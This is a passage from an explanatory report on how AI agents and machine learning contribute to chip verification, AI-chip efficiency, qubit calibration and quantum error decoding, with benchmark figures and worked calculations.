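*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can check circuit designs themselves. Each of its 95 tasks gives the agent a specification and the names of a design's inputs and outputs. The RTL is hidden, but the agent can run simulations on the design. It must list the features that need testing, plan the tests and build a complete test environment in the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), the industry's standard framework. The environment must include a reference model, a separate program that predicts the correct output for any input.

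The benchmark then runs the agent's tests on the correct design and on ten copies, each with a different bug. To succeed, the agent must accept the correct design, catch all ten bugs and predict every output exactly. Its tests must also reach at least 90% on four measures of coverage, such as the share of RTL lines they exercise. This requirement is achievable, because human experts had first built a test environment for each task that reached more than 90% on all four measures.

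The best combination was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, its coding agent. It succeeded on 20 tasks, or 21%.

| Requirement | Tasks passed, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The test environment compiles | 95 |
| It accepts the correct design | 90 |
| The reference model is always right | 67 |
| It catches all ten bugs | 53 |
| It reaches 90% on all four coverage measures | 35 |
| All of these | 20 |

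Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, succeeded on 16. The benchmark doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better given its results on the processor cores.

The agents' code nearly always ran but sometimes lacked the right tests. GPT-6 Astra caught 86% of the bugs on average. It caught all ten bugs on 56% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 22% expected if it had missed bugs at random, so its misses were concentrated in certain designs. Qian and colleagues examined 50 of its failed attempts and attributed 35 to insufficient testing, 13 to errors in the reference model and two to simulations that ran too long.

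One network filter was supposed to accept only packets with the code 0800. The agent tested it with several wrong codes, but none that differed only in the last bit, so it couldn't detect a faulty filter that ignored that bit. On another task, the agent held an input steady for 64 clock cycles, so a faulty circuit that read the value from the previous cycle looked exactly like a correct one. An experienced engineer looks for inputs that separate the correct design from a plausible mistake, which testing many varied inputs does not necessarily do.

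High coverage can mislead because tests can exercise a line of RTL without checking whether the result is right. GPT-6 Astra met all the coverage targets on 35 tasks, but on ten of those it missed at least one of the ten bugs. Redwood's 95% coverage is good practice, but it doesn't show how many bugs the AI-written tests would have caught.

DVBench is a severe test in some ways. It gives no credit for catching nine bugs out of ten, and the agent doesn't see its coverage scores while it works, although engineers normally do. The best agent spent only about 16 minutes on each task, and would probably have done better with more time and coverage reports. But the all-or-nothing standard is reasonable for chips, because a single missed bug can force a company to buy a new set of masks.

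Other researchers get better results by giving the model less freedom. *AgentDV* (August 2026) reported that Claude could not build a working test environment on its own for any of nine designs. With a purpose-built framework around it, an average of 81% of its tests passed, though the pass rate doesn't measure how many bugs the tests would catch. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a more restrictive system in which the model only plans the test environment and ready-made templates supply the UVM code. The survey also cites case studies in which people still had to review the tests for completeness and correctness.

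Verification takes up so much of a project that faster RTL writing alone can't shorten the project much. It can add work, because every new version needs checking. Rewriting an existing circuit avoids most of this problem, since the old circuit defines the correct behaviour and an equivalence checker can compare the new one with it. This is probably why the strongest results, on Jalapeño and AMD's chips, come from improving existing designs. A new design has no such reference, and its specification is usually a document in plain English that can be vague or wrong.

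### GPT-Synopsys

On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a joint model called GPT-Synopsys, which is meant to run Synopsys's design software as an expert engineer would. An engineer would set a goal, and agents would run the tools, interpret the results and change the design until they had a verified result for the engineer to review. According to *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026), OpenAI gets a licence to use the software in developing the model, and the two companies will share the revenue over a multi-year agreement.

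Access to commercial design software may matter as much as the model. The software is expensive and its vendors restrict how customers can use it, so researchers often train and test their systems on open-source tools and old manufacturing processes. Synopsys's software would let OpenAI score a model's attempts with the same tools that chip companies use for real designs. Nvidia's adder experiments showed how much realistic scoring can matter. OpenAI was still training GPT-Synopsys in November 2026, and it said the partnership would help it base the model on reliable evaluations and extend it to more kinds of design problem.

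## How much of a new AI chip's gain comes from AI?

AI-made circuits probably account for about a tenth of Jalapeño's efficiency lead over the Nvidia chips that OpenAI compared it with. Most of the lead comes from a newer manufacturing process, newer memory and a design that only has to run models. AI may have contributed more by writing the chip's software and shortening the project, but no team did the same work without AI for comparison, so the size of those effects is a guess.

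### The August 2026 results

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Shan and colleagues work. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, on three open models with between 120 billion and one trillion parameters. OpenAI divided each system's throughput by the rated power of its chips, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The last column below gives throughput per chip, calculated by multiplying OpenAI's figures by each chip's rated power.

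| Model | Compared with | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Lead per watt | Lead per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5× | 0.8× |

At peak throughput, one Jalapeño does less work than one GB300, but its rated power is half as high. For a company short of electricity, work per watt matters more than work per chip. Rated power is an imperfect measure of actual use, because Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in sustained use on these tests. OpenAI didn't publish the Nvidia chips' measured power, so Jalapeño's true lead per watt could be larger or smaller.

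Jalapeño also finished a DeepSeek R1 request faster, in 1.65 seconds against 5.99 for the GB300. OpenAI's most dramatic figure, 104 times more throughput on the same model, is for the fastest response speed the GB300 could reach. The GB300 reaches only 1% of its peak throughput at that speed, so almost any chip that comfortably exceeds that speed would show a very large advantage.

These comparisons left out multi-token prediction, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the GB300 used this technique on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's lead per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times, according to ServeTheHome.

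Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They confirmed that the models did about as well on a standard maths test as they do on Nvidia chips, which matters because low-precision arithmetic can make a model faster but less accurate. They also note that tuning for single questions is easier than tuning for long agent sessions, for which OpenAI has not published results.

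### Newer silicon and newer memory

Much of Jalapeño's lead is visible in the specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, can perform 15 quadrillion. Per rated watt, Jalapeño can perform 1.8 times as many of these operations, slightly more than its measured lead on either model. The comparison is rough because Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 figure to the revised B0 chip, while the August tests used the first version.

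The other big difference is memory bandwidth. To generate an answer, a chip rereads the model's parameters for every token, so its speed depends largely on how fast it can read from memory. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and reads 15.4 terabytes per second. The GB300 uses the previous generation, HBM3E, and reads about 8. Jalapeño has nearly four times the GB300's bandwidth per rated watt.

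Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" for these reasons. A better one is Nvidia's Rubin, which uses HBM4 and the same TSMC process as Jalapeño, and whose tape-out came only a month earlier. Each Rubin compute die can perform 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at 900 to 1,150 watts. That gives

- Jalapeño: 13.4 ÷ 700 = 19.1 trillion operations per second per watt
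- Rubin at 900 watts: 17.5 ÷ 900 = 19.4
- Rubin at 1,150 watts: 17.5 ÷ 1,150 = 15.2

Jalapeño's lead in peak arithmetic per watt shrinks from 80% to between zero and 26% when compared with Nvidia's Rubin, a chip of the same generation. Rubin matches Jalapeño on this measure when run at its lower power setting.

Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño still did better than Rubin in actual use, producing more output tokens per megawatt without multi-token prediction than Rubin did with it. The remaining lead must come largely from how busy each system keeps its arithmetic units, which depends on the architecture and the software. Jalapeño pairs each group of cores with its own slice of memory and keeps a conversation's data there, so less of it has to cross the chip. It also has a separate fast network for the exchanges between cores that language models need most often.

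The Rubin comparison has weaknesses too. Both chips were running early software, and the Rubin results came from Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave in July. The two chips produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar, and Jalapeño's figure is partly due to Broadcom's profit margin being lower than Nvidia's, a difference that doesn't come from chip design.

Some of the efficiency also comes from features that OpenAI left out. Jalapeño reaches 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers but only 3.4 quadrillion on 8-bit ones, and 4-bit arithmetic may be too imprecise for training. Nvidia sells Rubin for both training and inference, so Rubin needs silicon and power for features that Jalapeño can omit.

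### What the smaller circuits are worth

OpenAI's estimate of the area that AI saved in Jalapeño's vector units rose from the 8% that Shan and colleagues reported in August to 13% in November. The company hasn't explained the difference, and its estimate for the matrix units stayed at 10%. It also hasn't published how much of the die these units fill. Suppose it is 40%, and the average saving is 11%:

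0.40 × 0.11 = 0.044

The AI-made changes would then free about 4% of the die. Smaller circuits usually also use less power. If the units draw 40% of the chip's power and their power falls by the same 11%, the whole chip uses 4.4% less and is about 1.05 times as efficient. Without the AI-made changes, a lead of 1.5 times would have been 1.43, and a lead of 1.9 would have been 1.82. Because the causes multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the circuits 7 to 11% of the lead.

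The saved space helps more if OpenAI filled it with additional arithmetic units. It seems to have done so, since it says the smaller circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip. The same 40% of the die could then hold 1 ÷ 0.89 = 1.12 times as many units. But the extra units also draw power, and they help more when the chip is reading a prompt than when it is writing an answer and waiting for memory. A 12% gain is therefore a generous upper limit under these assumptions.

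Gains on individual circuits shrink at each step up to the whole chip. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline for one 16-bit multiplier and a 10% smaller matrix unit, which is only part of the die. The B0 revision improved performance per watt by roughly 25%, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of that came from AI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also said that human designers could have found all of the optimisations but would have needed weeks, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. If so, designers would have achieved part of the 4% without AI on a longer schedule, and AI's real contribution was to save time.

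### Programs written by AI

A chip's speed depends on its kernels, the small programs that run each part of a model on it. Jalapeño's kernels are written in low-level code, and some are about 3,000 lines long. In OpenAI's tests on the chip itself, AI-written kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the versions human experts had already written.

This is a far larger effect than the circuit savings, but it applies only to those parts. If they took up half of the model's running time and became 1.6 times faster, the total time would fall to

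0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.6 = 0.81

of the original, so the whole model would run 1.23 times faster. The half is an assumption, since OpenAI didn't publish the real share. It also didn't say how long the experts had spent on their versions, and a first draft would be much easier to beat than months of tuning.

AI-written software clearly helped produce the August results. OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention used in DeepSeek R1 until it prepared for the benchmark, and Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. With Codex, the team brought the three open models to high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks, a gain that could not have come from circuit changes because the chip already existed.

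Codex can also write kernels for Nvidia's chips, so a fair comparison would give both chips the same amount of AI tuning. However, OpenAI designed Jalapeño around AI programmers. Its cores fetch data from memory in advance, and the chip wastes time if the data arrives late. Finding a good fetching pattern for every size of calculation is tedious, which could put human programmers off such a chip, but an AI agent can try many patterns and measure each one. AI may therefore have improved the hardware indirectly, by making a design practical that engineers would otherwise have avoided.

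### The schedule

An advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to develop, and often longer, according to Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. OpenAI took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which would save 9 to 15 months. Shan and colleagues count from when OpenAI began hiring the team, which makes it 16 months and reduces the saving to 2 to 8 months. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half, which is true only of the nine-month figure.

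Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says AI agents make each engineer more effective. In Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, he describes engineers starting "hundreds of them" to run verification, shrink circuits and adjust the design until every signal meets its deadline. He also said that hardware agents can't simply write code, compile it and test it as software agents do. Verification takes about half of project time, so help with it could matter a great deal, but OpenAI hasn't published how many engineer-hours or weeks the agents saved on verification.

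Brockman gave a more modest account, saying that AI had taken weeks off the production schedule, while the gap between nine months and a normal cycle is 39 to 65 weeks. His remarks were mainly about circuit optimisation, so they may leave out savings elsewhere.

In its June 2026 announcement, the company credited the speed to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon, and OpenAI's own models. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an unusually strong team. It also helped that OpenAI had no older chips or software to stay compatible with. Its engineers wrote circuits in XLS, a hardware language that shortens the work with or without AI.

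No second team built the same chip without AI, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from AI. The closest comparisons are Meta's and Microsoft's AI chip programmes, which Shan and colleagues describe as struggling despite having started much earlier. Both companies also have access to strong AI models, so their difficulties suggest that such access isn't enough to make a chip project fast.

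### Where earlier gains came from

AI chips improved enormously before AI had much to do with designing them. At Hot Chips in 2023, Nvidia's Bill Dally explained how the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in a decade. Dally divided the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000. Counted in doublings, they contributed these shares:

| Cause | Gain | Share of the total |
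|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× | 10% |

Shorter numbers help so much because multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers requires 64 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit ones requires 16. Jalapeño's fourfold gain from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic matches this ratio. More complex instructions, such as one that multiplies whole blocks of numbers, save the time and energy a chip would otherwise spend fetching and scheduling many simple instructions.

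The 13% for manufacturing is probably too low. Over the decade, the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chips rose from about 7 billion to 80 billion, and designers needed many of them for the extra arithmetic units that the new instructions use. Only a little of the increase came from larger dies, which grew from about 560 to 814 square millimetres and can't grow much more because the lithography limit is 858. Dally's list has no entry for AI-designed circuits, although the last chip on it, Hopper, contains many copies of them.

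Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos of the research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), a study of 47 chips. For a fixed number format, peak performance grew by about 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on specialised units raised it roughly another tenfold. At 35% a year, a one-off gain of 4 or 5% from better circuits equals seven or eight weeks of ordinary progress.

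AI could still contribute to the larger factors, for example by finding number formats that lose less accuracy or by comparing many more architectures. The published savings on Jalapeño come from redesigning arithmetic circuits, where there is less to gain.

### How to isolate AI's share

For the circuits, OpenAI could answer most of the question with files it probably already has. It could lay out the whole chip twice, once with the original arithmetic units and once with the AI-made ones, using the same software, clock speed, voltage and temperature, and compare the two layouts' power and speed on the same models. OpenAI didn't give Shan and colleagues those conditions for its area figures. Its performance simulator wouldn't be reliable enough on its own, because it is accurate to within 5% of measured hardware and the expected difference is about that size, though errors that affect both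 designs equally would cancel out.

This test would show how much better the AI-made circuits are than the originals, which are probably not the best that humans could do. To measure AI's advantage over people, engineers would need to be given the same starting circuits and the same number of weeks as the AI. Another trial could give conventional optimisation software as much computing time as the models used.

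AI's effect on the schedule is harder to test, because companies don't build the same chip twice. But a large chip has dozens of blocks, so a company could randomly choose which ones its engineers verify with AI agents, then compare the hours spent and bugs missed in the two groups. Even then, time saved on one block would bring tape-out forward only if the rest of the project was waiting for it.

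## How does machine learning help control qubits?

Machine learning has cut the error rate of an expertly tuned quantum processor by about 20%, and language-model agents now do some of the routine tuning that takes experts days. These gains are easier to measure than AI's contribution to Jalapeño because a team can test expert and learned settings on the same quantum processor on the same day. Machine learning helps most when thousands of settings affect one another and drift, and it usually adds little to standard methods for a single isolated qubit.

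### What engineers tune

A superconducting qubit responds to microwaves at one frequency, usually a few gigahertz. The control electronics send pulses to carry out gates, which are basic operations on one or two qubits. For a two-qubit gate on Google's processors, the electronics shift both qubits' frequencies and briefly switch on the coupling between them. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Sivak, Morvan and colleagues (2025) tuned five settings for each single-qubit gate, seven for each two-qubit gate and eight per qubit to correct for distortion in the wiring. Their largest experiment, which stored one logical qubit in 97 physical ones, had 2,657 settings.

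Qubit control settings interact, because moving one qubit to a quieter frequency can bring it too close to a neighbour's frequency. The settings also drift as defects in the material change and the instruments warm or cool. Error correction works only if gates fail less than about 0.1 to 1% of the time.

The standard approach is to use a physical model to separate the settings and then measure them a few at a time. Engineers find a qubit's frequency by sweeping the microwaves until the qubit responds. They find the pulse height by raising it and watching the qubit swing between 0 and 1. Software can run each experiment after the ones it depends on, and this has worked on processors with around 100 qubits.

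### Choosing frequencies for a whole chip

On one of Google's 68-qubit processors, engineers had to choose a resting frequency for each qubit and a meeting frequency for each of 109 connected pairs, or 177 frequencies in all. With only ten options each, there would be 10<sup>177</sup> combinations. Reducing one kind of error can increase another. A qubit is least sensitive to magnetic noise near its maximum frequency, but neighbours that are all set there disturb one another. Some frequencies coincide with defects that drain the qubit's energy, and large frequency jumps distort the control pulses.

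Klimov, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing quantum gates towards the scale of logical qubits*, estimate the total error of a set of frequencies F as

E(F) = sum over all gates g and error types m of w<sub>g,m</sub> × ε<sub>g,m</sub>(F)

Each error term ε comes from physics and measurements of the chip, and each weight w reflects how much that error matters when many gates run at the same time. The model has about 40,000 error terms but only 16 weights that the team fitted to data. A search program called Snake then optimises a few neighbouring frequencies, fixes them and moves along the chip.

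With random frequencies, the median error per cycle of gates was 1.67%. Snake cut it to 0.72% in about two minutes by optimising up to five frequencies at a time. Optimising them one by one gave 0.98%, and a search over all 177 at once still gave 1.08% after nearly two hours. The team's headline figure, a 3.7-fold reduction, compares average errors extrapolated to larger processors. The median fell by a smaller factor, 2.3, because a few gates with very high errors inflate the average for random frequencies.

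Google's earlier comparison with a human expert is more informative than one with random settings, which no engineer would choose. *The Snake Optimizer for Learning Quantum Processor Control Parameters* (2020) reports that, on a 53-qubit processor, the program worked about 10,000 times faster than the expert and achieved a median two-qubit gate error about 20% lower. These gains came mostly from physics and search. When Klimov and colleagues left only one of the four error types in the model, the results were hardly better than random.

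Snake can also repair a chip after it drifts by re-optimising only the gates that now perform poorly. This removed about 48% of the outliers and usually took less than a tenth of the time of a full run. *Model-based Optimization of Superconducting Qubit Readout* (2023) describes how Google used the same search to choose readout settings.

### Shaping the pulses

Besides 0 and 1, a superconducting qubit has higher energy levels. The step from 1 to the next level often differs from the step from 0 to 1 by only about 200 megahertz. A short pulse contains a spread of frequencies, so it can push the qubit into that unwanted level. The standard remedy, called DRAG, adds a second component to the pulse in proportion to the slope of the first:

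Ω<sub>I</sub>(t) = (A/2) × [1 + cos(2πt/w)]

Ω<sub>Q</sub>(t) = −(α/Δ) × (slope of Ω<sub>I</sub> at time t)

Here A is the pulse's height, w its length, Δ the difference between the two energy steps, and α a coefficient that engineers tune.

Gradient methods don't assume a fixed pulse shape. They cut the pulse into short slices, simulate its effect on the qubit and calculate how the result would change if each slice were slightly higher or lower. Then they adjust every slice in the direction that improves the result and repeat. A 25-nanosecond pulse with one-nanosecond slices and two components has 50 adjustable numbers, while DRAG mainly needs A and α. But the result depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which may miss some of the ways real wiring distorts pulses.

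Reinforcement learning can avoid the simulation by trying pulses on the real device and scoring the measured results. But each attempt takes time, and the device may drift during training. Several groups have used the method on isolated gates. For error correction, Google kept the DRAG shape and let its agent adjust A, α, a small frequency offset and two phase corrections for each gate. Google set its error-correction records with this conventional shape, so pulse shape is probably not what limits its processors.

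### Telling 0 from 1

To read a qubit, the electronics send a microwave pulse to a small neighbouring circuit called a resonator. The returning signal has a phase shift that depends on whether the qubit is 0 or 1, but it is noisy, so software has to classify a short recording. *Superconducting Qubit Readout Using Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2025) describes two traditional methods. A boxcar filter adds up the recording and compares the total with a threshold. A matched filter first multiplies the signal at each moment by

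weight = (average for 1 − average for 0) ÷ (variance for 1 + variance for 0)

Suppose a recording has two moments. The signal averages 0 at both moments for a qubit in state 0, and 1 and then 4 for a qubit in state 1, with a variance of 1 throughout. The matched filter's weights are 0.5 and 2. If the recorded signal is 3 and then 0.5, the boxcar total is 3.5, which is above the halfway point of 2.5, so the boxcar filter classifies the qubit as 1. The matched filter gives 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is below its halfway point of 4.25, so it classifies the qubit as 0. The matched filter is more likely to be right because it gives more weight to the second moment, when the two states differ most.

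If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), no set of weights separates signal from noise better than the matched filter's, so a neural network has little to add for a qubit with its own line. *LUNA* (2025) reports that learned classifiers help especially when several qubits share a line. On a shared line, a pulse meant for one resonator also drives its neighbours and biases their results, as *Multi-Stage Mamba-Based Architecture for Fast and Scalable Superconducting Qubit Readout* (2026) explains. Even then, the room for improvement can be concentrated in a few qubits. In a five-qubit test in *Spiking neural networks for streaming qubit readout* (2026), the matched filter reached a fidelity of 0.896, and one qubit caused most of the loss.

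*Efficient measurement of neutral-atom qubits with matched filters* (2025) trains its filters by regularised least squares, a standard statistical fit that guards against overfitting. An FPGA could apply these simple filters within nanoseconds and keep updating their weights as the equipment drifts.

### Learning from detected errors

Google's error-correction experiments used to stop whenever the processor needed recalibrating. Useful quantum programs may have to run for days or months, so Sivak and colleagues looked for a way to tune the processor using data that error correction already produces. They tested this in a memory experiment, which stores a logical qubit and repeatedly checks it for errors. Without errors, certain combinations of check results are predictable. An unexpected combination, called a detection event, shows that there was an error nearby. The decoder already needs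 these events, and Google's agent gets a higher reward when there are fewer of them.

The logical error rate would seem the more natural reward, but it is unsuitable. Logical errors become too rare to count quickly as the code improves, and one number can't show which of 2,000 settings is at fault. During a real computation, nobody knows the correct logical state to compare against. Detection events are frequent and local. The team's simple model of the code predicts that

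fractional fall in logical error rate = (d + 1)/2 × fractional fall in detection rate

where d is the code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the stored data unnoticed. Measurements on the processor roughly agreed. At distance 5, cutting detection events by 1% cuts logical errors by about 3%.

For each setting, the agent keeps a best guess and a spread, which together define a bell curve. It has no neural network. In each round, or epoch, it draws 40 complete sets of settings from these curves and runs each for 100,000 error-correction cycles. If the sets with a slightly higher pulse on one gate produced fewer detection events around that gate, the agent raises its best guess for that pulse height. The update rule is proximal policy optimisation, which AlphaChip also uses.

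The agent uses the chip's layout to determine which settings affect each detection signal. In a distance-5 experiment with 1,582 settings, each signal depended on about 302 of them, so the agent ignored the rest when learning from that signal. In simulations with up to 38,670 settings, the number of epochs it needed didn't grow with the size of the processor.

Google's experts first calibrated the Willow processor by conventional methods and spent several days resolving difficult cases by hand. The agent then lowered the logical error rate by about a further 20%, in five runs on each of two codes. By the formula above, a reduction of that size requires only about a 7% fall in detection events at distance 5. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because the processor drifted during the hours or days of training while the expert settings stayed fixed.

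At distance 7, the logical error rate reached a record low of 0.077% per cycle, but that result also depended on a neural-network decoder. With the same simpler decoder used for both experiments, the rate was 0.142%, down 37% from 0.227% in Google's earlier Willow experiment. The agent accounts for only part of that reduction, which also reflects other improvements in the processor and its calibration.

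To test stability, the team deliberately made some settings drift on a distance-5 code, in sudden steps, waves and on-off patterns. By adjusting 924 settings, the agent lowered the logical error rate by 24% and its variation by a factor of 2.4, compared with fixed settings. Retuning the decoder as well improved these figures to 31% and 3.5. However, the team retuned the decoder after the experiment, on saved data, so 2.4 is the better measure of what the agent achieved while the processor was running. Against the processor's natural drift, the agent suppressed slow fluctuations in the logical error rate by about 4 decibels, a factor of 2.5 in power.

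The agent also recovered after the team worsened the settings until the logical result was random. It returned to the experts' level in about 1,000 epochs. At one to ten minutes per epoch, that took between 17 hours and a week, so conventional calibration is still the sensible way to start.

Speed is also the main obstacle to steering a long computation. Sivak and Klimov (2026), in *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors*, compare the method to tuning instruments while the music plays. In the experiments, however, a typical run lasted 25 cycles, or about 25 microseconds, and each started from a fresh quantum state, so a bad trial setting did no lasting harm, whereas it would damage the data in a long computation.

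The team simulated that case with a distance-3 code and 41 settings. Steering beat fixed settings when each oscillation of the drift lasted longer than about 150 epochs, or about four and a half minutes on a machine with one-microsecond cycles. It could not keep up with faster disturbances, such as the burst of errors from a high-energy particle. Google has published the data and the mathematics but not the code.

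### Agents that run the calibration

Someone still has to decide which measurement to run next and whether a strange graph means a bad qubit or a bad measurement. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, used a language-model agent to make these decisions on a 112-qubit superconducting processor in Beijing. They first recorded experts working with the agent on smaller chips and turned the sessions into written procedures with acceptance rules. For instance, the agent saves a new setting only if the fitted curve explains more than 90% of the variation in the data. The table compares the agent's results with an expert's on the whole chip.

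| | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 4.7 hours | 18–24 hours (estimate) |
| Qubits with a valid energy-loss measurement | 108 | 112 |
| Qubits with a valid dephasing measurement | 102 | 110 |
| Median energy-loss time | 96.2 µs | 95.7 µs |
| Median dephasing time | 7.9 µs | 14.4 µs |

Dephasing time measures how long a qubit keeps its phase, and longer is better. The agent's figure is about half the expert's because the agent didn't tune each qubit precisely to the point where magnetic noise affects it least. Xu and colleagues correctly call this a difference in operating point, not a fault in the device, but choosing the operating point is part of calibration. On a random subset of 16 qubits, the results were closer and agreed on 14. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8. The work covered only single-qubit steps, not two-qubit gates.

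Guo, Ye and colleagues, a second Beijing team, ran a longer test, described in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026). Their agent maintained a processor made of laser-trapped rubidium atoms for 90 days and logged 877 tasks, from aligning lasers to optimising two-qubit gates. People started the tasks and handled anything outside the written procedures, and ordinary software enforced safety limits, such as a cap on how far a mirror could move in one step.

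The 877 tasks include failed and inconclusive ones. The team didn't measure whether the agent made better decisions or saved labour compared with normal operation. When the agent wrote its own analysis script, it sometimes reported the experiment as failed after one unsuccessful curve fit. Its decisions became stable once the team made it use the laboratory's existing conventional routine, which retries the fit from different starting points.

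AI agents do worse when the evidence is ambiguous. At MIT, GPT-5.6 Sol measured a six-qubit chip largely on its own but sometimes needed expert help with weak or noisy signals, according to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants*. In April 2026, the best general model scored 72.3 on *QCalEval* (2026), a test of reading calibration graphs, and a specialised Nvidia model scored 74.7.

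In *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) let an agent keep notes on the quirks of one simulated chip. On a difficult chip with a tight measurement budget, the notes raised the worst two-qubit gate fidelity from 0.678 to 0.787, still far below the 0.99 or more that error correction needs.

The highest success rate so far comes from a narrower job, relocking the lasers in neutral-atom computers when they lose the correct frequency. The company QuEra had Claude develop a controller to do this. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, the controller recovered from 695 of 700 deliberate disturbances, usually in under six seconds, while an expert can need five to ten minutes. Four specialists had earlier spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script for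 known faults, but QuEra's figures don't compare the controller with that script.

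## How well do neural networks decode quantum errors?

Neural networks are the most accurate decoders with a realistic chance of keeping up with a quantum computer, but their lead is much smaller on real processors than in simulations. On data from Google's Willow processor, a neural network made 16% fewer logical errors than the best conventional decoder in the same experiment. In simulations of larger machines, neural decoders have made up to 240 times fewer errors than conventional decoders that are fast enough to use. Decoding corrects the errors that remain after engineers tune the qubits, and a more accurate decoder lets them build each logical qubit from fewer physical ones.

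### A code with three qubits

The three-qubit repetition code stores a 0 as 000 and a 1 as 111, or a combination of the two. Reading the qubits one by one would destroy a combination, so the computer instead checks whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree. Both 000 and 111 pass both checks, so the results, called the syndrome, reveal nothing about the stored data.

| Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Likeliest error |
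|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | none |
| differ | agree | qubit 1 flipped |
| differ | differ | qubit 2 flipped |
| agree | differ | qubit 3 flipped |

The decoder has to guess, because more than one error fits each syndrome. If qubits 1 and 2 differ and qubits 2 and 3 agree, either qubit 1 has flipped or both of the others have. When each qubit flips 1% of the time, the probabilities are

- qubit 1 alone: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98%
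- qubits 2 and 3 together: 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0099%

The decoder should pick qubit 1, and it will be right 99 times out of 100. The code fails only when at least two qubits flip at once, which happens about 0.03% of the time, compared with 1% for a single unprotected qubit.

The best guess depends on the noise. Suppose qubit 1 flips 0.1% of the time and the other two flip 10% of the time. A flip of qubit 1 alone produces the same syndrome as a flip of the other two together, but the first has a probability of 0.08% and the second 1.0%, so the double error is 12 times likelier. A decoder that assumed equal error rates would attribute the syndrome to qubit 1 and usually be wrong. Real processors have uneven and complicated noise, so a decoder that learns from a processor's own data can beat one that relies on a simple noise model.

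### The surface code

The repetition code above catches only flips between 0 and 1. Qubits also suffer phase flips, which change the sign between the two parts of a combination. The surface code, the leading code for superconducting processors, catches both. It has a square grid of d × d data qubits, where d is the code distance, with d² − 1 measure qubits between them. Each measure qubit checks up to four neighbouring data qubits. Half of the checks catch bit flips and half catch phase flips. One logical qubit therefore needs

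d² + (d² − 1) = 2d² − 1

physical qubits, which is 17 at distance 3 and 97 at distance 7.

The checks can also be wrong, so the processor keeps repeating them. A detection event is a check result that differs from the same check's result in the previous round. A misread check usually causes events in two consecutive rounds, because the result changes and then reverts. When a data qubit flips, two neighboring checks usually register events. At distance 7, a run of 250 rounds gives the decoder 12,000 check results to interpret.

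A chain of errors that crosses the whole grid changes the stored data without triggering any check. The shortest such chain has d errors, so larger grids are safer if the physical qubits are good enough. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's quantum team gives the approximate rule

ε<sub>d</sub> ∝ (p ÷ p<sub>threshold</sub>)<sup>(d + 1)/2</sup>

where ε<sub>d</sub> is the logical error rate at distance d and p is the physical error rate. The suppression factor, Λ, is the logical error rate at one distance divided by the rate at the next distance up, which is two larger. It roughly equals the threshold divided by p. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, each step up in distance halves the logical error rate. If it is above the threshold, a larger code makes things worse. The threshold depends partly on the decoder, so a better decoder can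 raise Λ without any change to the qubits.

### Matching and tensor networks

The usual decoder for the surface code is minimum-weight perfect matching. It draws a line between every two detection events that a single error could cause, and gives the line a weight of

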